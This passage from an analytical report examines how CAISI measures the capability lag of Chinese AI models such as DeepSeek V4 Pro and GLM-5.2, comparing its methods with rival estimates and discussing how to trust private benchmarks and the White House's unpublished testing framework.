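The effect is larger in CAISI's actual data because items vary in difficulty, so each extra percentage point corresponds to a larger increase in ability. GPT-5.5's lead of 20 percentage points in the weighted average corresponds to 460 points on the scale, or 23 per percentage point. Contamination could explain the different gaps on the two software tests only if it had added about 25 percentage points to V4 Pro's SWE-bench score. SWE-bench has a weight of 10%, so this would have raised the average by 2.5 percentage points, or about 58 points on the scale. Removing that increase would lower V4 Pro from 800 to roughly 740, level with GPT-5.4 mini.

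If most of the 35 models have seen a benchmark, the effect is harder to notice. The fit would treat the items as easy because nearly every model solves them, and a model that had never seen them would look weak for failing. Including private tests reduces the share of the score that comes from leaked items but doesn't reveal the problem. To detect it, CAISI could estimate each model's ability separately from public and private items and compare the two, as *GIM* did for its own items. CAISI has the data to do this for the May models, though the private estimate would be based on only two benchmarks.

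### Accuracy on a fixed test and on similar items

A margin of error also depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February as NIST AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalized accuracy as its performance on the wider population of similar items that could have been in the test.

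Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 OTIS-AIME problems and never solves the other six. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, because another 30 problems of the same kind might have been easier or harder for it. Repeating the test on the same problems won't reduce that error.

Evaluators often report this second kind of error without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could rely on such a difference to decide which model did better on that exact test, but should not use it to choose a model for other science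 questions.

The publication recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory (IRT). These estimate an ability for each AI model and treat the difficulty of each test item as a random draw from a population. This method requires more assumptions than a plain average, but it usually gives narrower uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks.

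The difficulty ratings that GPQA's question writers gave their questions were only weakly related to how hard those questions were for models. If someone uses experts' ratings to match a private test's difficulty to a public one's, the private test could therefore still be harder for AI models, which would create a gap in scores unrelated to contamination.

Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two other tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but their scores varied more from question to question. On the logic problems, scores varied more between attempts at the same question than between questions. An evaluator with a limited testing budget would get a more precise result by adding questions to the table test and repeating questions in the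 logic test.

CAISI's capability claims are about generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of tasks that a benchmark's items represent, because a lag on one particular list of puzzles matters little by itself. CAISI doesn't say whether its margins of 28 points treat the items as fixed or as a sample. For PortBench, the wider population is other command-line tools that a model might port, not software engineering as a whole. Statistical methods can't determine how well porting represents the rest of a programmer's work.

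### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws one line for the US frontier and one for the Chinese frontier. A model counts as frontier if it outscores every earlier model from the same country. In July CAISI fitted straight lines to these models by least squares, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason before answering. It shades a 95% band around each line. The band applies to the whole line, so a straight trend that leaves it at any point is statistically inconsistent with the data.

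If the US line rises by b points a month, a Chinese model that is g points below the line lags by g/b months. CAISI reports this kind of lag when it says the US frontier leads the Chinese one by roughly eight months. It also compares individual models, finding that V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier on 7 August 2025.

The rate of progress determines how much time an error in the score represents. If GPT-5's score was also about 800, the US frontier rose by 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points would then equal about two weeks of progress. The 58 points from the contamination example would equal about a month, so V4 Pro's lag would be nine or ten months instead of eight or nine. This average hides uneven progress, however. Opus 4.6 was only 199 points above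 V4 Pro's level six months after GPT-5 came out, and GPT-5.5 added another 261 points in under three months.

The eight-month lag measures how long ago a US model reached V4 Pro's level. China's next models could take more or less time than that to reach GPT-5.5's level.

In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. China's apparent gain of two months on the US in less than two months comes from comparing results from different tests. The July suite had no abstract-reasoning benchmark and added ExploitBench. PortBench is the only held-out test among the nine current benchmarks. CAISI doesn't state the July weights, but if it again weighted the domains equally, PortBench would have 12.5% of the weight.

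Leaving out ARC-AGI-2 shrinks V4 Pro's deficit to Opus 4.6 from about 8 points to 5 on the May data, with domains weighted equally. GLM-5.2 would benefit in the same way if it is as weak on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as V4 Pro, but CAISI did not report its score on them.

The two Chinese models also scored similarly in the July table. GLM-5.2 led V4 Pro by 7 points on CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro's score was partly estimated, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on the other seven benchmarks they shared. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. If the July scale put V4 Pro level with GLM-5.2, V4 Pro's lag would be under four and a half months. CAISI published the May scores as numbers but showed the July ones only in a chart. If it published both models' scores from a single fit, readers could see how much of the apparent gain is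 real.

### Rival estimates

Others have measured the same lag and mostly found it to be shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July, estimates the lag for cyber ability alone. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag from an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

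| Estimate | Models | Tests | How the months are counted | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, some held out | From the release of a similar US model | 8 |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI reads them | V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | From the release of similar US models | 2 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, and a separate cyber scale | From the release of a similar US model | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
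| Epoch AI, May | Best open model on each day | Composite of many benchmarks | From the last day the leader was not clearly better | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Its own cyber tasks | From the release of a similar closed model | 4 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | From the first closed model to score at least as high | 3.4 |

Part of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI comes from how they measure the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI refits its index on many random resamplings of the benchmark scores. It counts an open model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them, which is a lenient test. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six.

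Epoch AI also counts a model's lag from a later point. In its data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If no other model passed 151.6 in between, the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level in November, so the model was five months behind at its release by Epoch AI's stricter rule. With the same scores, counting from the release of GPT-5, the nearest earlier leader, would put it more than eight months behind.

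The two organisations agree more closely on the size of the capability gap than on how long it is in time. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed V4 Pro, which came out a day after GPT-5.5, level with GPT-5. Both therefore put the best open models behind by about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although Epoch AI had no index score for V4 Pro at that time.

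Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because it can't count models that companies haven't released. It also says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to raise public scores. Adding private tests to the index would probably move Epoch AI's estimate towards CAISI's.

AISI compares success rates directly instead of fitting a scale. It ran the models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for closed models with similar success rates. By this measure, GLM-5.2 lags closed models by four months and V4 Pro by five. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months on similar tests, so it concludes that the gap has narrowed.

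The upper figure of seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on simulated networks. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5, which beat it on The Last Ones, was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

GLM-5.2 trails closed models by 3.4 months in yaroslavvb's estimate and by six months in CAISI's. Both count from the release of a closed model at the same level, so the estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, which yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an older model.

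Some widely reported figures measure differences in score rather than lags in time. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3% in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on LiveBench, a public test, with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. If scores on a test are rising slowly, a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. In CAISI's May results, V4 Pro was only 5 points behind GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience.

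Estimates of the gap can also start from the leading model instead of the lagging one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report that put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a month before Opus 5.5 came out, so the figure can't be the time between the release of an equally capable US model and that of GLM-5.3. A gap measured this way grows whenever a US company releases a better model, even if GLM-5.3 was closer to the frontier at release.

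## Whether outsiders can trust results they cannot reproduce

Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on GPQA to check CAISI's score of 90%, but nobody outside CAISI can check the model's 44% on PortBench. Readers have to trust that the tasks are sound, that CAISI ran them properly and that it reported what it found. Some are reluctant to do so because CAISI's job includes securing American dominance in AI standards.

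### Objections to the May 2026 evaluation

ollin, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, pointed out that two of the tests with the widest gaps, CTF-Archive and PortBench, were CAISI's own private benchmarks. ollin took this to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was weaker on unfamiliar tasks. But ollin added that a less charitable reader might say American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

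ollin was wrong about CTF-Archive, which is public, though CAISI did not label it so until July. The other test that CAISI called held-out, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which can run the same tasks without the government. PortBench is therefore the only one of the nine tests that clearly fits the complaint.

Removing PortBench changes the comparison only a little. With the five domains weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 8 points less than Opus 4.6 and 20 less than GPT-5.5. Without PortBench, the gaps are 7 and 17 points, and without CTF-Archive as well, they are 5 and 12. Almost all of the remaining gap to Opus 4.6 comes from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize could check those scores, but it would have to recalculate them because CAISI averages across tasks, which differs from ARC Prize's official method.

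ollin also worried about mistakes. An evaluator who doesn't mean to favour anyone can still tilt a comparison by investigating a suspiciously low score from one model and accepting a similar score from another.

CAISI's evaluation describes two safeguards that bear on these objections. First, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. If so, it can't have run 30 tests and reported the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. It could still have chosen tests that it expected to suit American models, because its 2025 evaluation had already found that DeepSeek lagged most in software and cyber tasks. A national-security tester would naturally cover those subjects, so choosing them is not evidence of bias. But CAISI doesn't date the commitment, point to a public record of it, or say whether it also fixed the weights and token budgets in advance.

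The second safeguard is that CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had damaged the model or run it with the wrong settings. The match is weak evidence that the agent software worked properly, because answering GPQA questions doesn't require tools. If the software misread some of V4 Pro's commands, the model's scores on PortBench and CTF-Archive would fall without any change in its GPQA score.

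SWE-bench Verified is a partial check on this, because CAISI used the same agent software there and V4 Pro came within 5 points of Opus 4.6. A fault that appeared only in longer tasks could still have gone unnoticed. CAISI could address this by publishing how often each model's PortBench runs ended in an error.

### A government grading its rivals

Readers had a reason to suspect a political motive behind the September 2025 evaluation. In NIST's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

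The scores support only part of Lutnick's claim. "Trailing far behind" is fair for the cyber tasks but not for general knowledge, where DeepSeek V3.1 nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. A low score also doesn't make a model dangerous to rely on. The hijacking and jailbreaking results, which Lutnick could have used to make his case, are better evidence of danger.

The May 2026 evaluation was more restrained and included a result favouring DeepSeek, which an agency determined to make Chinese models look bad could have left out. In 2025, NIST had emphasised that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

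NIST also has a record of testing foreign products on secret data. Developers from many countries submit software to its face-recognition tests, and Chinese companies such as Yitu ranked near the top in 2018. That record helps CAISI's credibility, but CAISI has a mandate to assess an adversary's technology, which the face-recognition programme didn't have.

### Private test owners and their customers

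Bansal and Maini (2025) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that a company selling both training data and private evaluations has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients, a concern that applies to Scale AI. They add that bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, because the same experts may write a model's training data and later judge its answers.

Bansal and Maini tested this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for the experts at two rival companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude separately judged which response was better.

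| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On a chess-style rating scale, the Claude-trained copy would be 81 points ahead with Claude as the judge and 7 points behind with GPT-4o, even though neither company had leaked a test question.

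Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but their experiment can't measure each judge's bias separately, because both figures come from the same difference of 93 judgements, divided by different totals. Claude could be biased and GPT-4o fair, or the Claude-trained copy could be slightly better and both judges biased. The experiment does show that the choice of judge can change which model wins. Human experts may favour their own style less than language models do.

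PortBench largely avoids this problem because hidden test cases decide the score. CAISI's safeguard tests are more exposed to it because language models judge whether a response complies with a harmful request. CAISI could have people grade a random sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers and keep the staff who produce training data apart from those who run tests. *IBIB* (2026), a paper on a private benchmark for business AI systems, discloses that all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells these systems. It also discloses that they have used up their reserve of private test material and that one of the benchmark's maintainers is responsible for the answer key. These disclosures identify possible sources of bias, but readers still cannot check the results for it, and the paper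 concedes that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

### What happened with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. It had a conflict of interest and many hidden errors.

OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now acknowledges its support. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a check.

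FrontierMath's problems were therefore hidden from every developer the benchmark was supposed to rank except OpenAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a company with the problems could also use them to choose between versions of a model.

The errors came to light in 2026. In May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. On 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The reference site systems-analysis.ru gives the breakdown:

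| Problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. The old scores were therefore mostly reliable for deciding which model was best, but they understated how much difficult mathematics AI could do.

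Errors like these are hard to notice while models still fail most of the problems, because a wrong answer in the key looks the same as a problem that is too hard. Mythos Preview's score of 80% on PortBench offers some reassurance, since it means that test cases that reject every correct program can account for at most about a fifth of the credit.

Anyone who doubts the results of a public test can investigate, but outsiders had to wait for Epoch AI to review its own work on FrontierMath. Publishing the FrontierMath problems would not necessarily have exposed the errors sooner, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit revealed its faulty tests.

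### Ways to check a test without publishing it

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes private benchmarking as having a trusted third party run the tests. PortBench has no third party, because CAISI builds the tasks, runs them and publishes the scores. Several arrangements could give outsiders more reason to trust its scores.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Risk to the test |
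|---|---|---|---|
| Published sample items | Unclear instructions and bad scoring | Faults in the other items | Developers can imitate the samples |
| Outside audit | Faulty items and misreported scores | Faults the auditor lacks the expertise to see | One more organisation has the items |
| Cryptographic commitment | Items changed after the results came in | Bad items and badly run tests | Very little |
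| Second institute runs the same items | Faulty software and misreported scores | Faults in the items themselves | More copies and more exposure to developers |
| Later release | Most kinds of fault | Anything that matters before the release | Ends the test's useful life |

To make a cryptographic commitment, the evaluator puts each item through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters:

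commitment = H(r ‖ item).

Here H is the hash function, r is a long random number that the evaluator keeps secret, and ‖ means that the two are joined. The evaluator publishes the commitments before testing any models. Changing a single letter of an item would produce a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make a different item that produces the same string. When the evaluator later releases an item and its r, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published commitment. Without r, a developer who guessed that PortBench included a certain tool could hash that tool's files and look for a match.

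CAISI could use the same method for its list of benchmarks, weights and token budgets. Outsiders could then check its claim that it committed to them in advance. CAISI would have to publish the commitment with a date, because an evaluator that made ten commitments in private could later reveal only the one that suited it.

Commitments would also make sample items more informative. CAISI might pick the best items if it chose the samples itself, so it could commit to every item and let a public lottery decide which to release. Suppose PortBench has 100 tasks and the lottery picks ten. If all ten are sound, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than a quarter of the whole set is faulty. This limit is loose, but it would have been enough to catch a problem on the scale of FrontierMath's. CAISI could no longer use the ten released tasks as private ones.

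The best way to address concerns about mistakes in CAISI's software is to have a second institute run the same items with its own software. UK AISI is the obvious candidate because it already publishes with CAISI. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 does not show that each institute ran the same private items separately, so it is not quite this kind of check. Readers who suspect CAISI of favouring American companies may not be satisfied by a check by a close ally. Singapore's institute, which has already taken part in confidential testing, might be more persuasive.

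Releasing the test later works particularly well for open-weight models. If CAISI published the PortBench tasks in 2028, anyone could still download V4 Pro and see whether it scores 44%. They could check GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI still offered it.

Encrypted evaluation, such as the system that Rajore and colleagues built, keeps the questions secret from the model's developer and the model secret from the benchmark's owner, but it doesn't show whether the questions are good.

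### Private questions, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a test's content private but publish its design, including what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades.

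PortBench has no published equivalent of those studies. CAISI could check whether models with higher PortBench scores also do better when programmers use them to port real software, and it could publish the results without revealing any tasks. In May 2026, CAISI promised a fuller description of its method for combining scores.

Truong and colleagues count the scoring and aggregation rules as content, so their proposal would allow an evaluator to hide them. Economic models give some support for this, because a developer who doesn't know how much each test counts has to spread its effort across all of them. Hiding the weights would be a mistake for CAISI, because they strongly affect how far V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6, and a reader who suspects bias needs to see them.

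They also rate trust in NIST's face-recognition tests as high because NIST is "government-backed, neutral". Critics doubt CAISI's neutrality when the government has a stake in the result, so a public design matters more for CAISI than it did for face recognition.

NIST has drafted reporting standards of its own. In January 2026 CAISI released an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it asks evaluators to:

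- State what they want to measure and how they will use the results.
- Document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the goal directly or is only a proxy.
- Design the procedure so that results are comparable across models, and guard against cheating, especially if models have internet access.
- Report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

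CAISI's May evaluation meets some of these recommendations. It gives the token budgets and names the agent software. It reports margins of error for the combined scores but not for each of the nine benchmarks, though CAISI added those in its July assessment. It also lists PortBench under software engineering without discussing how well porting small tools represents that field, although the draft recommends that evaluators identify such proxies.

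NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. It is unclear whether it has since issued a final version.

### Limits on what CAISI may publish

In June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The halt was to last while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models internally.

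The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked for their resignation in April. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic.

CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and, with UK AISI, its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Either the halt was narrower than reported, or officials lifted it or made exceptions. Both assessments were of Chinese models, which would be consistent with an exception for those. If the government allows CAISI to publish results about foreign models but not American ones, readers would get a one-sided picture even if each publication were accurate.

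The US centre for AI safety had stopped publishing its research by November, according to the Associated Press. Officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). La Nación's longer version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, adds that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

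The Associated Press relied on two unnamed former officials for its account of the new reporting arrangement. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please American technology companies. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but a larger budget wouldn't help outsiders if the results stayed secret.

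### The unpublished White House framework

The June executive order created a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the programme's framework by early August, but the administration has not published the framework.

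The programme includes a private test with more direct consequences than PortBench. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, a classified benchmarking process determines which models count as frontier models. Outsiders at least know PortBench's task type and scores, but they don't know what the classified test measures, what score makes a model count as frontier, or which models have reached it.

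There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the programme's real value is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including in cyberattack and defence, which the government would want to keep private. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should withhold details that could help an attacker. But it argues that the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria are safe to publish, and that without them the public can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political favour. The second argument is stronger, since a definition reveals much less than a test question.

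The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, with no outside oversight. The White House replied that it would not "broadcast" the details to everyone just because the framework was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

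On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is the law's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But TecnoAndroid had reported that the framework was not classified, so either part of it is classified after all or the government has changed its position. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.
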